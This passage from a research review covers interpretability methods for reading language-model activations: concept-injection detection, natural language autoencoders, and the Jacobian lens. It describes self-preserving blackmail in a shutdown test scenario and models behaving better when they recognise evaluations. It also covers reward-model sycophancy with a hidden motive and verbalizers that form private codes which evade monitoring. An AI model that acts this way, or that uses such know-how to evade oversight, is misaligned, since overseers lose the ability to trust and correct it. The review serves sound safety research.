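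The gates mattered less for naming the concept than for detecting it. To test naming, the team wrote the start of the reply, in which the model said that it had detected a thought, and the model then named the concept. Returning the gates to normal reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Detection worked best when the concept was inserted in the middle layers, whereas naming improved with insertions towards the end of the network. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's evidence, which came only from models' replies.

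The account is incomplete, because removing the top-ranked carriers reduced detection only modestly and the role of attention is unclear. Most of the work also concerns one model, chosen partly because researchers had already published the tools for reading its features.

### How training affects detection

Before it was trained to be an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect a thought in 42.3% of trials without an insertion and in about the same share of trials with one. Lindsey also found no real detection in Claude models at that stage. To find when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers published versions from each stage of training.

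The ability to notice inserted concepts first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which gives a model pairs of answers and trains it to favour the better one. The researchers then ran short training experiments and subtracted the false-alarm rate from the detection rate. The difference was +14.4 percentage points when the model trained on preference pairs, −13.5 when it only imitated the preferred answers, and +0.6 when the 'preferred' labels were randomly shuffled. The training data did not need to cover any particular subject. The researchers do not know why learning to compare answers has this effect.

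Training may also hide models' ability to notice inserted concepts. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that models learn to deny having thoughts as part of learning to refuse.

They also trained a single vector and added it in every trial. On 100 concepts not used in its training, the model's detection rate rose by about 75 points, and the rate at which it both detected and correctly named the concept rose by about 55, still without false alarms. Because the vector was the same in every trial, it could not have supplied information about which concept was present, so that information must already have been available in the activations.

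Training the model itself works even better. According to Macar and colleagues, the models trained in *Steering Awareness* (Rivera and Africa, 2025) detected up to 95.5% of insertions and named up to 71.2% of new concepts, with no false alarms. In one of these models, Gemma 2 9B, vectors that started in different directions gradually turned towards a shared "detection" direction as they passed through the layers. Training can therefore largely overcome most models' current failure to name inserted concepts.

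### Replications and failures

A general bias towards "yes" seems to explain the results in some small models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with factual questions whose answer is no, across 40 combinations of layer and insertion strength. Insertions made "yes" more likely by almost exactly the same amount for both, with a correlation of 0.999. According to the study, this may not hold for models as large as Claude.

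Tests without a yes-or-no answer avoid the problem. Macar and colleagues report that Victor Godet found the same bias in Mistral-22B, but later found that a model could still do better than chance on a detection task without yes-or-no answers.

Other work suggests that models detect more than they report. Pearson-Vogel, Vaněk and colleagues inserted concepts into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only during the first part of a conversation, then asked about them later. The model rarely reported them, although its middle layers contained signs of detection. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection might work, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in trials where their models answered "no". In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an insertion, but the last layers suppressed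 them.

The researchers also found that later computations could distinguish the inserted concept from others on a list. This might suggest that the model knows which concept was inserted, but Lederman and Mahowald reply that the vector's effects can persist without the model recognising them.

### From disturbances to ordinary decisions

Even perfect detection of insertions would not explain why a model answered 95 to 36 + 59. The features that produced 95 are normal for that sum, so a mechanism that responds to unusual activity would not detect them. An explanation must also identify what led to the answer, and models are much worse at identifying the content of a state than at detecting that it has changed.

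The components that detect anomalies may still have wider uses. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to report simple signals that arise in their own processing, without a researcher inserting them, and the same components helped to produce these reports. But the study leaves open whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning.

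*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that language models notice inserted concepts. Its experiments inserted what it calls a pain state into a model's activations. The state changed the model's behaviour and could still be read from the activations where the model formed its answer. The model could learn to name the state without error, but without that training it reported the state no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. A state can therefore influence a model's behaviour without the model reporting it, even when the model can learn to do so.

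A more relevant experiment would insert a concept that changes an ordinary decision, such as which of two job candidates to recommend, and then prompt the model to explain the decision. A faithful explanation would cite the concept when it changed the recommendation and omit it otherwise. The "bread" experiment comes closest to this. In that experiment, the model's output described the forced word as its own choice and gave an invented reason for it.

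## Natural language autoencoders, which put activations into sentences

A language model can be in a state without reporting it, so instead of relying on its reports, some researchers train another language model, called a verbalizer, to take an activation from the model under study (the target) and write a description of it. Ordinary training would need examples of correct descriptions, but nobody knows what the correct description of an activation is. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic published a way around this problem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They also trained a reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation. The verbalizer earns a higher reward the closer the reconstructed activation is to the original.

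### Verbalizers that answer questions

Some earlier verbalizers needed no training. Patchscopes and SelfIE, two methods from 2024, copy an activation into a language model while it processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is", and researchers read the continuation as a description. A later method, LatentQA, trains the verbalizer to answer questions about an activation, using answers researchers know from the text that produced it. In one training example, the user had told the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, and the verbalizer has to use the activation to say how the assistant engages the user.

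*Activation Oracles*, by Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), added classification tasks and predicting the text around an activation to this training. The resulting verbalizers could recover information that a target model had learned in fine-tuning but that was absent from the text it was reading. Anthropic's page on *Activation Oracles* describes a model trained to play Taboo, which hints at a secret word but never says it. The verbalizer could extract the word from the model's activations.

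Other researchers had more trouble. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers are often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently invent details when asked for specifics. Many apparent successes are also just what the paper calls text inversion, in which the oracle works out the nearby text from the activation and paraphrases it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes new training data designed to make text inversion less rewarding. This data modestly reduced both vagueness and invented details.

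A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the target thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without using the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use a method without questions, and they regard a description that mentions Russian unprompted as better evidence.

### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, involves three copies of one language model, which work as follows:

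1. The target, whose weights stay fixed, reads some text. Researchers take its activation h at one token and one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the network, and scale it to length 1.
2. The verbalizer reads a fixed prompt in which h, multiplied by a constant, replaces the numbers for one token. It then writes a description z, consisting of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a copy cut off after the chosen layer, reads only z and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.

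Training tries to minimise

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Predicting h̄ every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Suppose a layer has two units and the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and always returning that average gives a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 for each. If the reconstructor instead returns (0.8, 0.6) for the first activation, its error there is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4. If it also reconstructs the second exactly, the average error L is 0.2 and the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6. The published NLAs for three Claude models reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

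Nothing in L requires the description to be readable or related to h. Untrained copies also fail, because the verbalizer has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The team therefore began with ordinary training on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages cut off at random points and listed the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what came next. One passage, from a history of Korea, stopped at "Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary listed the need to complete the name "Joseon Dynasty", the formal chronicle style, and the account of a cabinet meeting that should follow. The verbalizer learned to produce such summaries from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learned to recover the activation from the summary. This initial training gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

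These summaries are Claude's guesses about what a model might be representing. Claude saw the passage but not the activation, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. For each activation, the verbalizer writes several descriptions, and each receives the reward −‖h − ĥ‖². Training makes the higher-reward descriptions in each group more likely. At the same time, the reconstructor learns from the new descriptions by ordinary regression, so the two models adapt to each other.

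A further term penalises the verbalizer for drifting from the way it wrote after its initial training. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

sum over possible next words of p × log(p / q)

where q is a word's probability after the initial training and p is its probability now. If two words each had a probability of 0.5 and the verbalizer now gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty is 0.37. If nothing has changed, it is zero. A string of gibberish that only the reconstructor could decode would have been very improbable at the start, so the penalty discourages it. In early runs without the initial training, some verbalizers did end up writing garbled text even as the FVE rose.

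As Šekrst and Geld point out, this makes the descriptions fluent by design. Their readability is therefore no evidence that they are right.

Slava Chalnev independently developed much the same method in *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, using the smaller model Qwen3-8B, but reached more pessimistic conclusions. The descriptions were usually right about the topic but were mostly guesses about the surrounding text. For a passage in which Alice gives apples to Bob, the verbalizer described Sarah giving away marbles.

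### A planned rhyme and replies in Russian

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. In one case study, Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Lindsey and colleagues had found that an earlier Claude model chose its rhyme before starting the second line. The NLA's description of the activation at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, although the word had not yet appeared in the couplet.

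To test whether this state affected the poem, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results, Δ, is a direction in the space of activations. They added it to the target's activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

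With α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation. At that strength and above, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited description did not change the rhyme in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently changed the rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an NLA trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan. It may have failed in Opus 4.6 because that model's plan is spread over several tokens or matters most at another layer.

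A second editing experiment addresses the concern that adding a "mouse" direction might simply make the word "mouse" more likely, as adding a "bread" vector does. The user asked for a random odd number, while a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always chose an even number. The researchers edited descriptions at one token of the formula so that even numbers were "penalized" instead of "rewarded", and added the resulting direction at that token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and the direction worked better than a random one. The edit named no number, so making the edited word more likely cannot by itself explain the change. However, the behaviour is brittle, and the team could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

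In the other case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a prompt written entirely in English. In one conversation, the user's mention of vodka did not seem to prompt the Russian reply. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed that word to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

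The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This discovery is good evidence that the descriptions contained useful information about the fault. It is weaker evidence that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, because an internal state that only prepared a Russian reply could have led to the same search and result.

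### Confabulated details

The descriptions in these cases also contain invented details. One description of the couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), uses it as an example of hallucination. A reader can catch such errors by checking the prompt, but an invented claim about what the model is planning or trying to do is much harder to catch.

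Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims about the text from the Opus 4.6 NLA's descriptions and judge whether they were true. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For the passage about Korean history, for example, the NLA named a historical source that the passage does not mention. True claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of nearby tokens. The team therefore advises readers to look for themes, to give more weight to a specific claim that recurs, and to confirm important findings by another method.

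This is sensible advice, but recurrence only partly protects against errors. Activations at neighbouring tokens share much of their content, and the same verbalizer describes them all. If it tends to misdescribe some state in a particular way, that mistake will recur too.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, although the team had expected further training to reduce confabulation. Deleting a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, so training should favor a verbalizer that makes true claims.

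Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation increased. They also tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The source text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims in these NLAs' descriptions. Yet a language model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The descriptions therefore contain a lot of information about the text, but much of it is in statements that are not true of the text.

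The percentages probably overstate how often the NLAs are wrong about activations, because Lek and colleagues check claims against the text up to the chosen token. A correct statement that the model plans to write "rabbit" would therefore count as unsupported. But this cannot explain every unsupported claim. For example, when an NLA read a sentence about the stage name of Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell, it gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

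### An autoencoder that started from false descriptions

If good reconstruction required true descriptions, an NLA that began with false ones should have to correct them to score well. An experiment on initialisation that Lek and colleagues cite tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. The experimenters trained one NLA in the usual way and started another from false descriptions. To produce these, they asked Claude to identify the important features of each passage and then write something related but entirely false. For a passage advertising a workshop on Latin American textile art, for instance, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

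After training, both NLAs described activations from 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 judged how many of their claims were true of the text, giving partial credit.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after initial training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims judged true after initial training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims judged true after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 0.7% |

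Reinforcement learning nearly eliminated the difference in reconstruction between the two NLAs but left the false-start NLA about a tenth as truthful as the normal one. It also made the normal NLA less truthful than it was at the start.

The experimenters suggest two reasons. One is that a few true details may be enough. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and the paragraph about the last token matters most for reconstruction. An NLA trained only on that final paragraph reached an FVE of 0.67.

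The other reason is that false statements can work as a code. If the verbalizer consistently calls dogs "cats" and cats "horses", every sentence is false, but a reconstructor trained alongside it can learn to translate. Claude's inventions can follow a less neat rule, as long as they vary with the passage in a way the reconstructor can learn.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, provides evidence that both can happen. He audited Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one claim at a time to a false alternative. The grounding of a claim c is

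r(description) − r(description with c changed)

where r is the quality of the reconstruction, from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect. The average description scored 0.84, but only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims lowered the score by more than 0.05 when he changed them. The true share is probably higher, since the test often missed content known to be in the activation. The score survived paraphrasing and collapsed when he masked the content words, so it depended mainly on the general meaning.

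Dingeto looked for codes by building artificial stories in which he knew every fact. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstructor came to rely on some false statements. A separately trained reconstructor relied on those statements far less but still used the true ones, which suggests that the two models trained together were using the false ones as a private code.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in the Claude NLAs by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their paragraphs and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information was not in the exact wording. But their test would miss a code of this kind, because a description that calls a dog a cat still does so after translation. Dingeto found his clearest codes in artificial stories, but a similar pattern appeared in Pythia-160M, a very small real language model.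 The reconstruction depended on 48% of the words that the verbalizer claimed were in the text, although only 6% were there. Whether the Claude NLAs contain such codes is unknown.

The false-start result has limits because Qwen2.5-7B is a small, older model and the experimenters used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's standard set-up. Claims from Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 are true far more often, at about 64% for themes, 28% for names and 24% for details. Yet this NLA reconstructs activations slightly less accurately than the small model's NLAs, with an FVE of 0.61, which is a further sign that more accurate reconstruction doesn't always come with truer claims.

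NLAs can also lose what they first learned. In another run, the experimenters told Claude to work a love of Carthage into its summaries. After 200 rounds of reinforcement learning, only 0.6% of descriptions still mentioned the city. The descriptions had a length limit, and praise for Carthage used up words that could have distinguished one activation from another. Training evidently removes content that does not help reconstruction, but it can leave in falsehoods that do.

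### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue that this problem would remain in a larger and better-trained NLA. Their argument has four steps:

1. The reconstruction score measures only how close the rebuilt activation is to the original.
2. To bring the two close together, a text needs to identify which activation it is about.
3. A text can identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.
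4. A faithful explanation has to be right about what the activation does. A good reconstruction score therefore does not show that an explanation is faithful.

They illustrate step 3 with an invented description, in which a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and "is the model deciding to soften bad news". The reconstructor may be able to rebuild the state from the list of words alone. If so, someone could delete the part about softening bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the score. An intervention could distinguish these descriptions, because they predict different changes in behaviour.

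*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a related prediction. A scoring model matched descriptions to the correct activation out of 40 candidates 95.0% of the time, and 94.9% of the time when one claim in the description was made false. Changing one word moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees on average, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the true activation, so this existing error can easily hide the effect of a small false claim.

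The editing experiments provide the best reply to Šekrst and Geld. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" altered the reconstruction enough to change which numbers Opus 4.6 chose, and the resulting direction affected the model in the way the edit suggested. These words describe the significance of a state, not just the text, so the result counts against any claim that such words are always decorative.

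Šekrst and Geld accept the result but deny that it supports the reconstruction score. The edited word led the reconstructor to a different region of the space, and the researchers learned what that region does by intervening on the model. A false description that led to the same region would have scored just as well. They add that the direction may work like an extra instruction that even numbers are penalised. If so, the result does not show what the original state was.

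They are right about the score, and their last point exposes a weakness in the editing test. Adding a "penalized" direction could change the model's choice even if the original activation contained nothing about rewards. Editing a detail the NLA had invented would be a useful control. If that steers the model just as well, then successful steering shows that the reconstructor can turn words into effective directions, but not that the verbalizer described the activation correctly.

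Šekrst and Geld still recommend the editing method as a simple first check. A researcher changes one claim in a description and sees whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score does not support that claim. If it does, the researcher can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the target's activation and see whether behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Šekrst and Geld also want NLAs to report claims that identify a state separately from claims about its role, and to mark claims about its role as hypotheses until they pass such a test.

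### Whose knowledge the verbalizer reports

A verbalizer is itself a language model, so it can produce a true statement from its own knowledge rather than from the activation. Chalnev gives the example of a target model halfway through a sum. If the verbalizer can infer the question from the activation, it may solve the sum itself and report a result that the target has not yet reached.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested how far this explains the success of earlier verbalizers. One standard test gives the target model some text about a subject, such as the United States, and asks the verbalizer for a related fact, such as its currency. Li and colleagues compared verbalizers that received activations to the same language model given only the text and the question.

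| Method | What it receives | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatentQA training | activations | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | one activation | 38% | 27% |
| No verbalizer | text | 64% | 68% |

The figures are average accuracies over six kinds of fact. A model that never saw the activations did at least as well, so the test cannot show that a verbalizer reads anything more than the input. The researchers then trained a separate model to recover the original text from the activations. Answering from the recovered text worked about as well as the LatentQA verbalizer on most of the six tasks, so recovering the text could account for much of the verbalizer's success.

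For a stricter test, the researchers invented people with favourite foods, sports, drinks and so on, and fine-tuned the target on their biographies. The verbalizer had never read these, so it could get the facts only from the target's activations. When the facts fitted stereotypes suggested by a person's name, the LatentQA verbalizer got the country right 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, its accuracy on countries fell to 3%, and its answers matched the stereotypes better than they matched the facts the target had learned. With made-up names and attributes, every verbalizer scored zero on every question.

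They also reversed the arrangement, giving the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target. The LatentQA verbalizer still answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values, but the verbalizer was evidently presenting its own information as the target's.

These experiments used models with about 8 billion parameters and did not use NLAs. A newer study of the released NLAs, *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), gives a more favourable result. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word (moon, ship or snow) without saying it. They gave all the copies the same prompts, which contained none of the three words, and used NLAs trained only on the original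 models.

At tokens where the text was identical, the copy's own secret word appeared in 12% to 25% of the descriptions, and another copy's word appeared in at most 2.8%. The text and the verbalizer's knowledge were the same for all three copies, so the difference must have come from the activations.

This seems to conflict with the scores of zero for invented people, but "moon" is a familiar word, and a copy that constantly hints at the moon probably represents it much as the original model did. A made-up food has no such familiar representation, so a verbalizer that has never learned about it may be unable to describe it. If so, verbalizers can report that a target is using a concept they share, but may miss or misname a category that exists only in the target. They would then be least reliable for learned categories that people have not yet named.

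Natural language autoencoders can also miss familiar content. Chalnev took activations from a model reading simple sums with two-digit answers. A probe could recover the first digit of the answer every time, but the verbalizer never gave the full answer and mostly mentioned round numbers such as 10 and 15. The absence of something from a description is therefore weak evidence that the activation does not contain it.

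The source of the knowledge also matters in Anthropic's audits. In one, auditing agents investigated a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to please the system that scores its answers, for example by adding chocolate to recipes. According to Anthropic, agents with an NLA identified the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents that had only other tools. The NLA clearly helped, but its verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so it had learned about the motive from the same training. It may have recognised the behaviour and supplied the explanation from memory. Using the same NLA on an unaltered Haiku, as Li and colleagues did with their invented people, would help show how often that happens.

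### Proposals for repair

Most of the 2026 proposals change the verbalizer or its reward. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) uses one model to reconstruct the target model's input text from the activation, without seeing any question, and another to answer questions from that text alone. This prevents the question from influencing the reconstruction. However, the method's purpose is then to recover the input text, so it reveals which parts of the input the activation preserves but little about what the target model did with them.

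Lek and colleagues try to improve the reward. They prove that when both vectors have length 1, the best average error for a given description is

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the best error is 2 with or without it. The verbalizer earns nothing for a true and useful statement.

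Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, which it must remove. If the noisy activation lies halfway between right and up, the description "horizontal" is now enough to identify the original as right. On three models, this method kept most of the gain in information while limiting the growth of confabulation and bad writing. The researchers acknowledge that the new reward can still favour false statements if they help to predict the activation.

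In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) give the verbalizer activations from 28 layers and a summary of earlier tokens. They also add a short final training stage in which a language model rewards true claims about the text and penalises false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer learned to avoid false claims by being vague. The reward covers only claims that can be checked against the text, so it does not directly train the verbalizer to be right about the model's reasoning.

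Bazzani and Mossing also built harder tests. In one, Qwen3-8B had to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or a book's period. For almost every wording of the question, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document. This suggests that the descriptions bring out information that the model has but does not normally use in its answers. In another test, a judge used the descriptions to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither the improvements nor training beyond the first 100 steps helped on this test. The activation may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

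More training sometimes made descriptions worse. After those 100 steps, the NLAs became less likely to mention a plausible method for solving a maths problem and less informative about the period of a book. Reconstruction kept improving, so someone who used the FVE to decide when to stop training would have missed the decline.

Dingeto changes the target model instead. His method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors while the target is being trained. Each predicts a chosen piece of information from a middle layer, such as whether a particular word has occurred recently, and this trains the target to keep that information easy to read. Researchers can then train a new probe to check a verbalizer's descriptions of that information.

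In the artificial stories, new verbalizers then described the chosen facts almost perfectly and developed no private codes. On Pythia-160M, RECAP raised the share of claimed words that were in the text from 6% to 44%, but the reconstruction still relied on many false claims. The probe was more reliable than the verbalizer. Given one true and one false claim, it ranked the true one higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. It also detected false claims that an adversary had chosen to keep the reconstruction score high.

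RECAP protects only the information that its designers choose in advance, and they must apply it while the target model is training. It cannot be used on a finished model or for a category that nobody thought to name. It also guarantees only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. When Dingeto altered the activations in which Pythia stored the chosen words, the model's behaviour barely changed.

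## When an internal state may be called a belief

A belief is supposed to affect what its holder does, so few people would say that Pythia believed a word had occurred when altering its record of that word made so little difference. Anthropic's researchers do use the term for their own models, writing that Claude sometimes believes it is being tested without saying so. If they are right, safety tests are less informative than they appear, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use.

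### Counting descriptions that mention a test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for this belief in Claude Opus 4.6 with their natural language autoencoders. In one test, the model learned that an engineer named Kyle was going to retire it and was having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

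To measure this across many conversations, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's side of each conversation and generated a description for each token. An automatic grader decided whether each description referred to a test. The researchers counted a conversation as showing awareness if at least one of its descriptions did. Two of them graded 186 descriptions by hand and found 97% agreement with the automatic grader.

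Even with that agreement, small errors could add up over 50 descriptions. If the grader wrongly flagged one description in 100, and its errors were independent, it would count 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of conversations as aware when none were. The comparison with ordinary use is better evidence that such errors are rare, because the method flagged only two of 50 internal conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The researchers treated this 4% as background noise. Measured awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never wrote that it was being tested. But with only 50 conversations for comparison, the true background rate could be as high as about 14%, so a result just above 5% is weak evidence of awareness.

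Both of the flagged Claude Code conversations were about designing evaluations, so the method can flag a conversation because testing is its topic. The grader also counted "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions that developers use to compare models. A model can recognise the style of these questions without believing that it is being tested, just as a student working through old exam papers knows that she is not sitting the exam.

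Comparing evaluations with ordinary use was one of three manipulations the researchers expected to raise or lower the supposed belief. In another, they recorded how the model's activations differed between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a matched prompt that did not. Adding this difference to the model's activations increased measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced awareness. The result is modest because the difference came from text about testing, so adding it may have introduced that topic into the descriptions whether or not the model believed it was being tested.

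For the third manipulation, Claude rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. One chemistry question with four lettered options became a message beginning "Hey, I ran an NMR on a compound I just synthesized in lab". Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their measure shows only the direction of a change, so a score of 20% does not mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail evaluation, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly wrote that it was being tested, and even descriptions of tokens right beside such statements did not mention a test.

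### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026 Anthropic published another method for reading activations. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change there would alter the model's final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of every word for an activation h is then

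scores = W × J × h

where W is the model's own last step, which converts its final layer into a score for each possible token. The words at the top of the list are those that h would, in an average context, make the model most likely to say now or later. Averaging removes effects that are peculiar to one prompt. The lens has no verbalizer that could make up a story, but it can name only concepts that correspond to a single token.

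Each word on the list has its own direction in the space of activations, so researchers can swap one concept for another. Suppose a layer has three units, with "spider" as the direction (1, 0, 0) and "ant" as (0, 1, 0). In the activation (4, 1, 7), "spider" has strength 4 and "ant" has strength 1. Swapping them gives (1, 4, 7), with the third unit unchanged.

The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answered 8, and the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the answer changed to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concepts also took effect earlier in the network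 than swapping the answers directly, which is evidence that the "spider" direction did not simply encode the answer "8". Anthropic invited outside commentaries on the work from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, and one commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on a model with publicly available weights.

In test scenarios, the lens often showed assessments that the model had not written down. When Sonnet 4.5 read a version of the blackmail scenario, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, "leverage" at the emails about the affair, and "survival" at the news of the shutdown. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, including "fake", "fictional", "benchmark" and "testing". After that, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from none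 of 180.

The fall from 71% to 3% is partly to be expected, because the lens finds directions that make a model say particular words, and removing them makes it say those words less. The increase in blackmail is more informative. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, suggests that knowledge of the test may have contributed to the model's good behaviour. But in the other 167 runs the model behaved well without those directions, generally on the ground that blackmail is wrong. The experiment also compared the altered model with an unaltered one. Removing 28 unrelated directions would show whether any disturbance of that size produces a few bad runs.

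The researchers repeated the three manipulations on Opus 4.6 with a simple score based on the words "fictional" and "simulation". The score rose and fell with the added direction as expected on all six evaluations, and it fell on all 11 sets of rewritten prompts. When a token flagged by the autoencoder method was compared with one that was not, the flagged token scored higher 85% of the time. The two methods fail in different ways, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the autoencoder's references to testing are entirely made up. Both methods could still be detecting the same state while the researchers and the verbalizer describe it incorrectly.

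### A belief about testing or a response to artificial prompts

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state distinguishes evaluations from ordinary use, but they deny that the three manipulations show it to be a belief. A state that tracked artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would respond the same way, because evaluations look more artificial than ordinary requests and the rewriting made them look less artificial.

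The words from the lens fit this rival reading fairly well. "Fake", "fictional" and "simulation" describe a situation without implying that anyone is assessing the model. A novel, for example, is fictional but isn't a test, and some tests, such as driving tests, take place in real situations.

To separate the two accounts, an experimenter has to vary the purpose of a conversation independently of its appearance. Simply announcing a test would not do, since a description might mention testing only because the prompt did. Instead, every prompt could state that sessions with odd numbers go to Anthropic's testers and sessions with even numbers go to customers. Two otherwise identical prompts would then differ by one digit. Crossing the session number with natural and artificial wording produces four conditions:

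| Wording | Session | State, if it is a belief about testing | State, if it tracks artificial prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | Customer | weak | weak |
| Natural | Test | strong | weak |
| Artificial | Customer | weak | strong |
| Artificial | Test | strong | strong |

The experiment works only if the model relies on the statement about session numbers, so the experimenter should first ask it, in separate runs, which kind of session it is in. The instructions could also require the model to add a reference code to its answer in test sessions only. The experimenter could then add the internal state during a customer session. The model should include the code if the state is a belief about testing, but leave it out if the state only tracks artificial wording.

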